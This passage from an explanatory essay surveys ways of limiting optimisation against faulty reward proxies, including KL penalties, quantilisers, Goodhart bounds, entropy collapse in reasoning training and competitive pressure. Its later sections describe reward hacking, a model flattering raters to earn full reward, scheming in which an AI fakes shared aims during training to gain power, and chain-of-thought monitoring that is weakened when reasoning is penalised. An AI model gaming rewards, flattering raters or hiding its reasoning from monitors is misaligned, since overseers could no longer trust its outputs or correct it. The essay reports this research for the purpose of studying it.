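Any β above about 0.008 does better than leaving the model alone, so the designer has plenty of room for error here. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. If she doubles every score and keeps β the same, she halves the effective penalty, whereas a quantiliser would behave the same as before because it uses only the ranking.

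### How much the proxy's error can grow

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple limit on what such a penalty lets through. Suppose the proxy's error, its score minus the true value, always lies within a range of width M. Moving from the reference policy to a new one then changes the average error by at most

M × √(KL/2).

The proof first bounds the change in an average by M times the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that share by √(KL/2).

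In the three-output example, the proxy understates output 1 by 0.28 and overstates output 3 by 0.24, so M is 0.52. At β = 0.03, the bound allows the average error to shift by up to 0.29. The proxy score rises by only 0.07, so the bound is consistent with the true value falling by as much as 0.22, although it actually rises by 0.12.

No choice of β would make this bound guarantee an improvement in the example. Pinsker's inequality also limits the gain in proxy score. The scores span 0.16, so the gain is at most 0.16 × √(KL/2), which is always less than the largest shift in error the bound allows, 0.52 × √(KL/2). This method can guarantee an improvement only if the proxy's errors span a narrower range than its scores, and a designer with a proxy that good has less need of a penalty.

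Distance from ordinary behaviour also does not show where the proxy's errors lie. Wahi works through an example with five outputs and two faulty proxies, in which ordinary behaviour has an average true value of 0.31. The first proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and as the penalty weakens, the true value rises to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The second gives a score of 0.9 to a worthless output that already makes up half of ordinary behaviour, so the true value falls from the start, to 0.20 at β = 0.2. The penalty only discourages departures from ordinary behaviour, so it cannot protect against errors in how the proxy scores common outputs. The designer could have detected this problem with Marklund and colleagues' covariance rule, because the covariance between score and true value is negative under the second proxy.

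### An imaginary opponent who changes the scores

A different way to see what the penalty achieves is to imagine an opponent. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximising the penalised objective is the same as maximising the average score after an opponent has altered the scores to do as much harm as possible. The opponent sees the policy first. If Δ(y) is the amount he subtracts from the score of output y, he must satisfy

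Σ p(y) × e^(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

He therefore has to raise one score if he lowers another. His best response to a policy is to subtract β × log(π(y)/p(y)), which penalises the outputs that the policy has made more common. Against the policy for β = 0.03, he takes 0.02 from output 1 and 0.04 from output 3, and adds 0.12 to output 2. All three then score 0.60, so the policy cannot gain by shifting probability among them. The theorem guarantees that no permitted change to the scores can push the average below 0.60.

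The constraint also limits what he can take from any single output to

β × log(1/p).

At β = 0.03, the opponent could take at most 0.12 from output 3, but the proxy overstates its value by 0.24. The guarantee therefore does not cover the actual error at the setting that works best in the example. That setting does well because output 3's lead over output 1 is so small. At β = 0.1, the opponent could produce the actual errors, but the guaranteed value is only 0.57, well below the untrained model's 0.743. Like Wahi's bound, this guarantee limits damage, and any improvement has to come from the quality of the proxy.

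Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a similar result for agents that earn a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is close to a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses every action equally often. Their opponent can make large changes to the rewards in states the agent visits often, as long as the average change is small. In one demonstration, a robot arm trained with the bonus learns many routes for pushing a puck to a goal. When the researchers add an obstacle, some of those routes still work, while an arm trained without the bonus keeps hitting the obstacle. The protection appears only when the bonus is fairly large.

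*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any list of ways the reward might be wrong, there is some reward function for which the randomness bonus produces the best worst-case policy. But finding that reward function requires solving the worst-case problem first, so the proof doesn't provide an easier way to start from such a list and choose a penalty to match.

The limit of β × log(1/p) grows slowly as outputs become rarer. At β = 0.03, the penalty can protect against an overstatement of up to 0.12 on an output that appears once in 50 replies, and up to 0.41 on one that appears once in a million. To stay within the limit, errors of size x must be rarer than e^(−x/β). If a proxy's errors become rare more slowly than that as their size increases, they will eventually exceed the limit, whatever the value of β.

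### Huge errors at almost no distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail badly in that situation. If the proxy score has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, and that errors are unrelated to true value. A policy can behave normally almost all the time but, with probability 10/t, produce an output whose error is above t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy score. The table compares how far this policy departs from reference behaviour with how far it would depart if the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), a light tail.

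| t | How often the policy exploits an error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that exploits more extreme errors can depart less from the reference policy. Its true value hardly changes, because the outputs that exploit the errors are of average quality and it otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the result is no worse than the reference policy.

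A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would rule this policy out, because it can make no output more than a hundred times as common as in ordinary behaviour, and at t = 1,000 the policy makes a class of outputs ten million times as common. The KL divergence stays small because it weights the logarithm of that ten-million-fold increase by how often the policy uses those outputs.

With light tails, a given KL divergence allows only a limited rise in the average score. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. This can fail if the error is not independent. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest scores then come from mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive,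 so selecting strongly for high scores does not improve the true value.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot roughly followed a normal distribution. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

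This is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't rule out rare high scores that the search missed, and the researchers expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Their theorem also doesn't establish that training would find the harmful policies, only that the penalty would not stop it. The light tails make it puzzling that Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall with learned reward models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value, whereas their favourable theorem assumes that errors do not.

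A developer can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but this introduces a new error if the true goal also has a heavy tail. For example, an agent that trades shares needs to avoid enormous losses, and a capped reward gives it no incentive to do so.

### Imitating people who would never do it

The penalty also depends on what the reference policy represents. A developer who trusts experienced clerks has to measure the system's distance from a model trained to imitate them, because she can't measure it from the clerks themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates.

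Suppose clerks would never approve a claim they knew to be forged, but a model trained to imitate them, having seen a limited number of cases, gives such an approval a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model is still an excellent imitation of the clerks. However, a policy that approves forged claims 10 per cent of the time has an infinite KL divergence from the clerks and a divergence of only about 0.37 nats from the model.

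More data would not solve the problem for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter ones, according to Cohen and colleagues' main theorem. For each hypothesis about the clerks, there is another that makes the same predictions until some simple event first occurs, and from then on predicts whatever actions maximise the reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, because their predictions have been the same so far. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy can then wait for the new event and pursue the reward for the rest of its existence, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14.

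The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because it uses up the simplest unprecedented events, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extraordinarily slowly. Nobody could build their idealised imitator, and no real system reasons like it, so the theorem is a warning about the direction of progress rather than a description of current models.

Their experiment tests one part of the argument, that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show while using little KL divergence. They used Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, both as the reference policy and as the student in a conversation. A second policy played the teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats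 (the unit used with natural logarithms).

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for many more turns. Silence was unlikely under Mixtral at first, so the teacher used much of its allowance in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7 per cent.

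A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only about 0.04 nats per token, but the teacher diverged once and benefited for the rest of the conversation. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to count the total divergence, not the average per token.

They don't blame KL divergence itself. A limit on the total probability moved would be worse, because the optimiser would move all it was allowed to the highest-scoring actions, even if the reference were a perfect model of the clerks.

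Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers every hypothesis about the clerks that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If clerks never approve forged claims under one plausible hypothesis, the imitator gives approval a probability of zero, and no policy at a finite distance from it can approve one. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the clerks is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy is at least as close to the clerks as it is to this imitator. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and if every action has zero probability under at least one plausible hypothesis, the imitator only asks for help.

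### Comparing where policies end up

Agents that act over many steps raise another difficulty, because small changes in their actions can lead to very different situations. Suppose a car that has stopped on a slip road stays there for another second with probability 0.9 in ordinary driving and 0.999 under a new policy. The KL divergence is only about 0.1 per second, but the average stop grows from 10 seconds to 1,000.

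*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, as Kosoy's quantilal control does for states. This comparison would heavily penalise the motorway policy that Pan and colleagues found, because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road. The paper also replaces KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*. To calculate it, one divides the new policy's frequency for each combination by the ordinary frequency, averages these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts 1. Because it uses the ratio rather than its logarithm, it reacts much more strongly when rare behaviour becomes common. In Kwa and colleagues' construction with t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

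Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward in ordinary behaviour, and measure each reward's improvement over the reference policy in its own standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Unlike Wahi's bound, this one can guarantee progress. In the three-output example, r is 0.88. At β = 0.03, the chi-squared divergence is 0.99 and the bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.83; the actual value is 0.86. At β = 0.005, the divergence is 23 and the guaranteed value falls to 0.54, just under the actual 0.55.

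The designer can also use the bound to set the weight of the penalty. If she subtracts the square root of the chi-squared divergence, weighted by √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, the best policy in the example gives output 3 about 5 per cent of the time and delivers 0.87, slightly more than a KL penalty achieves at any β. If she overestimates the correlation at 0.99, the policy still delivers 0.86. But missing output 3 in her sample would do as much harm here as when choosing q for a quantiliser.

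Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bring back the opponent. He may now choose any true reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, and the policy maximises its worst case. The worst case for a given policy turns out to be

r × proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy improvement)²).

A little algebra shows that this guarantee is never weaker than Laidlaw and colleagues' and is positive for exactly the same policies. The new formula gives a more accurate figure for how much improvement is safe, but it does not certify any additional policies.

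Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated tasks: motorway traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control, watering tomatoes in a grid, and RLHF. Each task's proxy has a known flaw. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and in the RLHF task a reward model with 70 million parameters stands in for one with 8 billion. They trained each policy five times with different random seeds. The baselines were Laidlaw and colleagues' method, a version of that method that measures the distance between policies more carefully, and, for RLHF, an ensemble of reward models.

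Their policies had the best worst-case reward but were only competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method maximises worst-case reward. The averages also leave out every run that reached a state the reference policy never visits, where the opponent could do unlimited damage. A fairer test held the policies fixed and scored them on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the robust policies had a higher average reward and less variation over most of the range of correlations.

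Measurement accounted for some of the difference. Developers have to estimate how much more often a policy visits a state than people do, usually by training a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from people's. In the original version of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, this network received too little training, so the policy could visit unfamiliar states without being penalised. Training the network properly reduced those visits considerably, with no change to the penalty.

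Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values in each task and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that every leading language model was trained with a KL penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, still includes the penalty in the standard objective for RLHF.

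Developers are more divided over using a KL penalty when they train models to reason. This training rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. DeepSeek kept the penalty when it trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Two months later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left it out of DAPO, an openly published training recipe, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The French company Mistral dropped it from its Magistral models that June, partly to avoid the computation needed to run a second copy of the model for comparison. NVIDIA's ProRL recipe, from the same year, kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent version of the model in training. A penalty used this way slows the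 model's movement away from its starting point without limiting how far it eventually goes. The largest American laboratories publish too little about their current models for outsiders to know which approach they use.

Dropping the penalty may do little harm if developers stop training in time, since Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping earlier did. The usual argument for dropping it is that a program makes fewer mistakes than a learned reward model. But as Wang, Tian and colleagues point out, a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for sound reasoning and for a lucky guess with made-up working.

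DAPO and Magistral evaluate their recipes mainly by scores on mathematics and coding tests, which do not measure how often a model games its checker. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured gaming after reasoning training but did not compare training with and without a penalty, so their results cannot show whether a penalty would have helped.

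## How slack gets used up

Slack often disappears less openly than when developers knowingly remove a limit by dropping a KL penalty. Training that rewards good answers also narrows the range of answers a model gives. People relax a limit because doing so improves the score, and organisations that keep a limit can fall behind those that don't.

### Training narrows what a model does

The usual measure of how random a policy is, its *entropy*, is

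H = −Σ π(y) × log π(y).

Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same output, and log k for one that chooses among k outputs with equal probability. In the three-output example, entropy is 0.78 for the untrained model, 0.31 for the penalised policy at β = 0.03, and zero for the maximiser.

Several forms of slack need variation in the model's replies. A quantiliser or soft best-of-n can choose only among replies the model still gives. If training has made the model give output 3 almost every time, 50 draws will produce almost nothing else, and no practical setting of q or λ will restore output 1.

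Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless developers intervene. According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the researchers trained eleven openly available models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual performance gain.

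One formula fits the relationship between entropy and the score R on test problems:

R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b are fitted constants. Because a choice among k equally likely tokens has an entropy of log k, e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is still choosing between. As that number falls towards one, the score rises in a straight line towards a ceiling of b − a. The two percentages fit this well. If a model starts with an entropy of 0.3, a fall of 73 per cent takes e^H from 1.35 to 1.08, which is 76 per cent of the way to 1.

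Cui and colleagues conclude that models improve by using up entropy and stop improving when it runs out. On these figures, a developer who stopped after 200 steps would keep about a quarter of the entropy and three quarters of the gain. Stopping there looks worthwhile, but a developer who wants to beat a rival's score will be reluctant to give up the last quarter of the gain.

To see why entropy falls, suppose a model gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, for an entropy of 0.50. If A is right and training raises its share to 90 per cent, entropy falls to 0.33. If B is right and training raises its share to 30 per cent, entropy rises to 0.61. More generally, a small update changes entropy by about

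−Cov(log π, change in logit),

where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The covariance is positive when training mostly reinforces outputs that are already likely. Cui and colleagues found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training, presumably because the models were usually right when they were confident.

Some entropy is lost without improving the model's answers. Common training algorithms *clip* each update, limiting how far it can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, so part of the change in entropy comes from the algorithm's settings. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the variety of the training data and the reuse of answers from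 an earlier version of the model also affect entropy. It reports that models that lose more entropy give less accurate estimates of how likely they are to be right.

Training on human preferences narrows behaviour too. In a 2023 paper, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained only to imitate good replies with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF models gave much less varied replies to the same prompt, and on some measures their replies to different prompts were also more alike. But the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar prompts.

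The narrowing can spread to people who use the models. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT than when written alone, but not when written with GPT-3.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to reward entropy directly. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes a version that aims to keep entropy above a minimum. But entropy is itself a proxy for the variety of sensible attempts at a problem that developers want. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes entropy as a proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths. A model can also increase its entropy by producing varied nonsense.

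*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses the term *entropy explosion* for a model becoming so random that noise drowns out what it could learn from its rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes both too little and too much entropy in successive versions of a search agent. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. In later work on the agent, entropy exploded before the developers found a workable range.

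*Clip-Higher*, a technique from the DAPO recipe, instead raises the limit on how much each update can increase a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. A higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise more in each update. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* favours this method over an entropy bonus for training models to reason, but *Quantile Advantage Estimation* found that performance still stalled later.

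Cui and colleagues target only the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their *Clip-Cov* method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and *KL-Cov* penalises changes to their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* lists settings for KL-Cov that apply the penalty to one in 5,000 tokens, so very few tokens may need this treatment.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the researchers' code in an open-source training library, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. GRPO, a standard algorithm for training reasoning models, is the baseline.

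| Method | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once the baseline's entropy had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. KL-Cov beat the baseline on all seven tests, and by a wide margin on the larger model. Clip-Cov scored below the baseline on one test, AMC, at both model sizes, contrary to the claim in the documentation that both new methods improved on every test. The published averages also differ by up to 1.3 points from simple averages of the seven scores.

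With a and b fixed in the entropy formula, more entropy means a lower score, yet the KL-Cov models had more entropy and higher scores. The formula and its ceiling therefore apply only to training without intervention.

A later comparison gives less reason to trust these methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested several of them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and no method was best across sizes and measures. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of the competition problems in MATH500. The best score at the larger size was DAPO's 77.2 per cent. Two other methods did better than DAPO when the model had 64 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, which is where variety should help most.

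In the same comparison, the larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent accuracy on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped giving final answers in the required format. When nearly all attempts fail, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Clip-Cov rarely intervened at that stage, so it did little to help the model recover.

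Developers can therefore slow the loss of variation, and sometimes improve performance by doing so. It is unclear whether this protects against Goodhart failure. In the three-output example, always giving output 1 and always giving output 3 both have zero entropy, but one is the best possible policy and the other the worst. The results above come from mathematics tests, which don't measure gaming. Developers also usually preserve entropy so that training can continue for longer and reach a higher score, which uses up the variation they preserved.

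### Tuning the limit against the score

Every form of slack has a setting that somebody must choose, such as q for a quantiliser, β for a penalty, n for best-of-n, or when to stop training. If the designer takes the obvious approach of trying several values and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, they are maximising the proxy by hand.

Suppose a team applies a quantiliser to the three-output example, starting at q = 1 and halving q as long as the average proxy score keeps rising.

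| q | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1/2 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 1/4 | 0.622 | 0.86 |
| 1/8 | 0.623 | 0.82 |
| 1/16 | 0.626 | 0.74 |
| 1/32 | 0.633 | 0.58 |
| 1/64 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Only the first halving raises the true value. From the third halving on, each one raises the proxy score by more than the one before, so the team sees increasing returns while the true value falls faster and faster. Best-of-n and the KL penalty behave the same way in this example, where the proxy score always rises with a larger n or a smaller β.

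*Embedded Agency* makes this criticism of quantilisers in particular. Performance appears to improve as the designer lowers the setting, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. Taylor's bound still holds, but it permits twice as much hidden harm each time the designer halves the setting.

Even careful people can feel pressure to turn the knob. A competent statistician, looking only at the latest data, advised Frankel and Kartik's college to give more weight to test scores. One answer is to fix the setting in advance and forbid anyone to change it, but a rule that is too rigid can make slack useless, as with the bank buffers that few banks were willing to draw on. A better answer is to tune against a sample of true scores, as HedgeTune does. But if the team consults the same sample repeatedly, that sample becomes a target too.

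### What happens when a test set is reused

Machine-learning researchers have long worried about this kind of reuse. They set aside a *held-out test set*, data that a model never sees in training, to check how well the model performs on new cases. A researcher who tries many models and keeps the one with the best test result has selected partly for luck.

Suppose 100 models would each answer 80 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and chance affects their scores independently. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, so the winner will score about 83 per cent on the test. With 10,000 models, the winner will score about 85 per cent. The error grows slowly, roughly in proportion to √(log k) for k models.

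Reused test sets have held up better than many researchers feared. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, and each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new. If the drop had come from overfitting, with researchers selecting models that happened to suit the old test, the latest gains would have shrunk or vanished on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

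Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their results on a public leaderboard. A separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the leaderboard.

A contestant who sets out to exploit a leaderboard can do much more damage. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 that a contestant can climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the task by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above average and combining them. Honest researchers don't do this, but an automated search rewarded for its leaderboard position might find a similar method.

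This evidence supports tuning slack on a sample of true scores, even if the team reuses the sample fairly often, but it doesn't support tuning on the proxy. A test set measures the right thing with some random error, so its faults are mild and regressional, and they shrink as the sample grows. In the table above, the proxy was wrong about output 3, and collecting more proxy scores would not have corrected that error.

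Even true scores help only if the sample contains the rare replies on which the proxy fails, however seldom the team reuses it.

### The cost of holding back

Even a team that understands all this may decide that slack isn't worthwhile. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI systems. They consider satisficers and quantilisers as a way to limit the damage from undetected faults in rewards. These methods could help because a system may need to search harder to find an exploit than to find the behaviour its developers want. But they also restrict the system's planning in every task, and Shah and colleagues do not expect the benefits to justify this restriction.

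Suppose a proxy is right in 99 tasks out of 100, and a quantiliser gives up 2 per cent of the value of each of those 99. It then loses the value of about two tasks for every failure it prevents. That loss is well worth accepting to prevent a blackout, but not to prevent one useless program. Whether to use a quantiliser therefore depends largely on how bad the failures are and on whether another safeguard would prevent them with a smaller loss of value.

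Shah and colleagues' judgement is an informed expectation, as they report no measurements of how much limiting optimisation reduces performance. They note that most methods for limiting it are untested in the most advanced systems, and call for more research on how much performance is lost. Their judgement also concerns limits on what a system does in use, so it is not an argument against stopping training early.

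Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about *myopic* training, which limits how far ahead an agent learns to optimise. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. If training rewards the agent for the final result, it has a reason to write easy tests. Myopic training never rewards the tests for what happens later. Instead, an overseer approves tests that look useful, and has no reason to approve one merely because a bad program could pass it. Of the methods that Shah and colleagues discuss under limited optimisation, this is the main one that researchers had tried on language-model agents. It is a form of slack because it keeps the long-run consequences of each step out of the optimisation. However, a crude version could leave an agent unable to plan ahead.

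Competition makes slack harder to keep. Scott Alexander's 2020 essay *Studies On Slack* describes an imaginary planet where a solar flare occasionally kills every animal without a shield. Shields raise an animal's energy needs by 1 per cent. If that means 1 per cent fewer offspring and the two types start out equally common, shielded animals will make up less than 1 per cent of the population after about 460 generations. When the flare comes, almost every animal dies. Shields put the animals carrying them at a disadvantage between flares, so selection removed a safeguard that the whole species needed.

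An AI company that limits how hard it optimises could be in a similar position. Its customers can compare products on speed and test scores every day, but may not see a rare failure for years. Companies do sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage for safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases and that it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Those requirements followed a serious incident in July 2026. A company may find it harder to justify such measures before anything has gone wrong.

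### When slack pays for itself

*Studies On Slack* also argues that some slack improves performance in the long run. It describes hypothetical eyeless animals that can evolve eyes only in three steps. An incomplete eye is useless, and each part raises the animal's food needs by 1 per cent. Under perfect competition, any animal with the first part loses to its rivals, so eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker, some animals with one or two parts survive by luck, and a descendant may acquire the third. Without any competition, eyes might appear but would not spread. The species does best with an intermediate level of competition.

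Alexander finds the same pattern in industry. Japan protected its carmakers with tariffs after the Second World War, which gave companies such as Toyota time to develop better production methods. American tariffs were low enough for these companies to show abroad that their methods worked. Bell Labs invented the transistor and Xerox's research centre invented much of the modern personal computer, both under the protection of monopolies.

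An animal or company can't provide this slack by itself, because it would lose to its competitors first. Alexander argues that the protection has to come from an outer layer of rules. For example, a body stops its cells from multiplying as fast as they can, and a university can give researchers tenure so that they don't have to publish every year. Good rules can spread if the bodies or universities that have them do better than others, but Alexander accepts that this isn't guaranteed.

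One strong objection from readers of the essay is that evolution can move in hundreds of thousands of directions at each step, while the story of the eye allows only one. If each of the three steps had 1,000 equally likely alternatives, blind drift would take the right path only once in a billion attempts. On this view, finding the right direction is harder than surviving the disadvantages along the way, and real partial eyes mattered because their small benefits guided evolution. Bell Labs likewise chose its researchers carefully and eventually pressed them to drop unproductive work; with slack alone, it would have produced a lot of useless research.

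Another reader checked some of the essay's evidence. In a 1976 study, experimenters selected for small insect populations. Cannibalism increased in some populations, while others developed more slowly or became less fertile. The essay reports only the cannibalism. The reader also attributes the spread of tenure largely to teachers organising in the nineteenth century, hundreds of years after the first universities, rather than to universities with tenure outliving those without it.

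The essay is best read as an explanation of how slack could help, with examples chosen to fit. It is consistent with Nohria and Gulati's finding that innovation was highest in departments with moderate slack. But helping a system innovate is different from protecting it against a bad proxy. In the essay's example, slack helped animals with eyes do better by the same standard of fitness that had nearly prevented eyes from evolving. If the standard is wrong, a system that uses slack to explore may find a better way to exploit it.

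### What survives when selection is loose

Loose selection also leaves room for things that nobody wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends during training to share its developers' aims to gain power later. In *On "slack" in training*, he compares strict training to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and loose training to a firm where employees can drink at lunch and pursue their own projects as long as they occasionally bring in some profit. He admits that the distinction is imprecise and might turn out to be misleading.

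Suppose developers train a model to help scientists and it acquires a general curiosity. This curiosity will sometimes distract it from helping, which lowers its reward. Strict training would tend to remove the curiosity, but loose training might not. Carlsmith tentatively prefers strict training because it gives developers more confidence about what kind of model they will get. He thinks relying on slack to produce a model with good aims is wishful thinking. Raters may sometimes reward a misleading answer, and slack may let a model depart from what they reward, but there is no obvious reason to expect that departure to make it more honest.

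The objection is serious, and it resembles the criticism of the AI that was indifferent between outcomes. Training might, for example, produce three models. The first is honest and earns 95 per cent of the maximum reward, because raters sometimes prefer a pleasant falsehood. The second tells raters what they want to hear and earns 100 per cent. The third is distracted by an unrelated aim and earns 90 per cent. Training that eliminates every model below 97 per cent leaves only the second. A cut-off of 93 per cent also keeps the honest model, and one of 88 per cent keeps all three.

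Strict selection can therefore do harm when the reward is faulty, because the strictest cut-off removes the honest model and keeps the flatterer. The case for slack is strongest in this situation, while Carlsmith's argument is strongest when the reward is good and the danger lies in the model's goals. Developers usually face both problems to some degree, and nobody knows what the three percentages would be for a real model.

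A reference distribution gives a partial answer to Carlsmith's question about direction. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, so if that behaviour was mostly honest, the model has some reason to depart from the reward towards honesty. Carlsmith mentions another possible answer, that a policy such as "just be honest" may be simpler than the alternatives. But the penalty compares only outputs, so it would treat two models with different aims alike if they gave the same replies throughout training. Armstrong's satisficer, which may build a maximiser because its threshold doesn't forbid it, shows how far behaviour can stray when nothing specifies how the slack should be used.

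Strict training doesn't solve this problem either. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects it ever meets, a model that wants anything made of gold will earn just as much as one that wants coins, so stronger pressure cannot separate them. Developers would have to show the model other gold objects, such as a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than a coin. Carlsmith treats the variety of training situations as separate from slack, which suggests that developers can test a model's aims in many situations without pushing it towards the maximum reward in each.

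### Reasoning that developers try not to grade

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. OpenAI tries to leave this text out of the models' rewards. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitors (usually other AI models) that read the chain of thought can be far better at detecting misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions and answers. But if developers punish a model for what it writes there, they may change the text without changing the behaviour, and the text will then be less useful as evidence.

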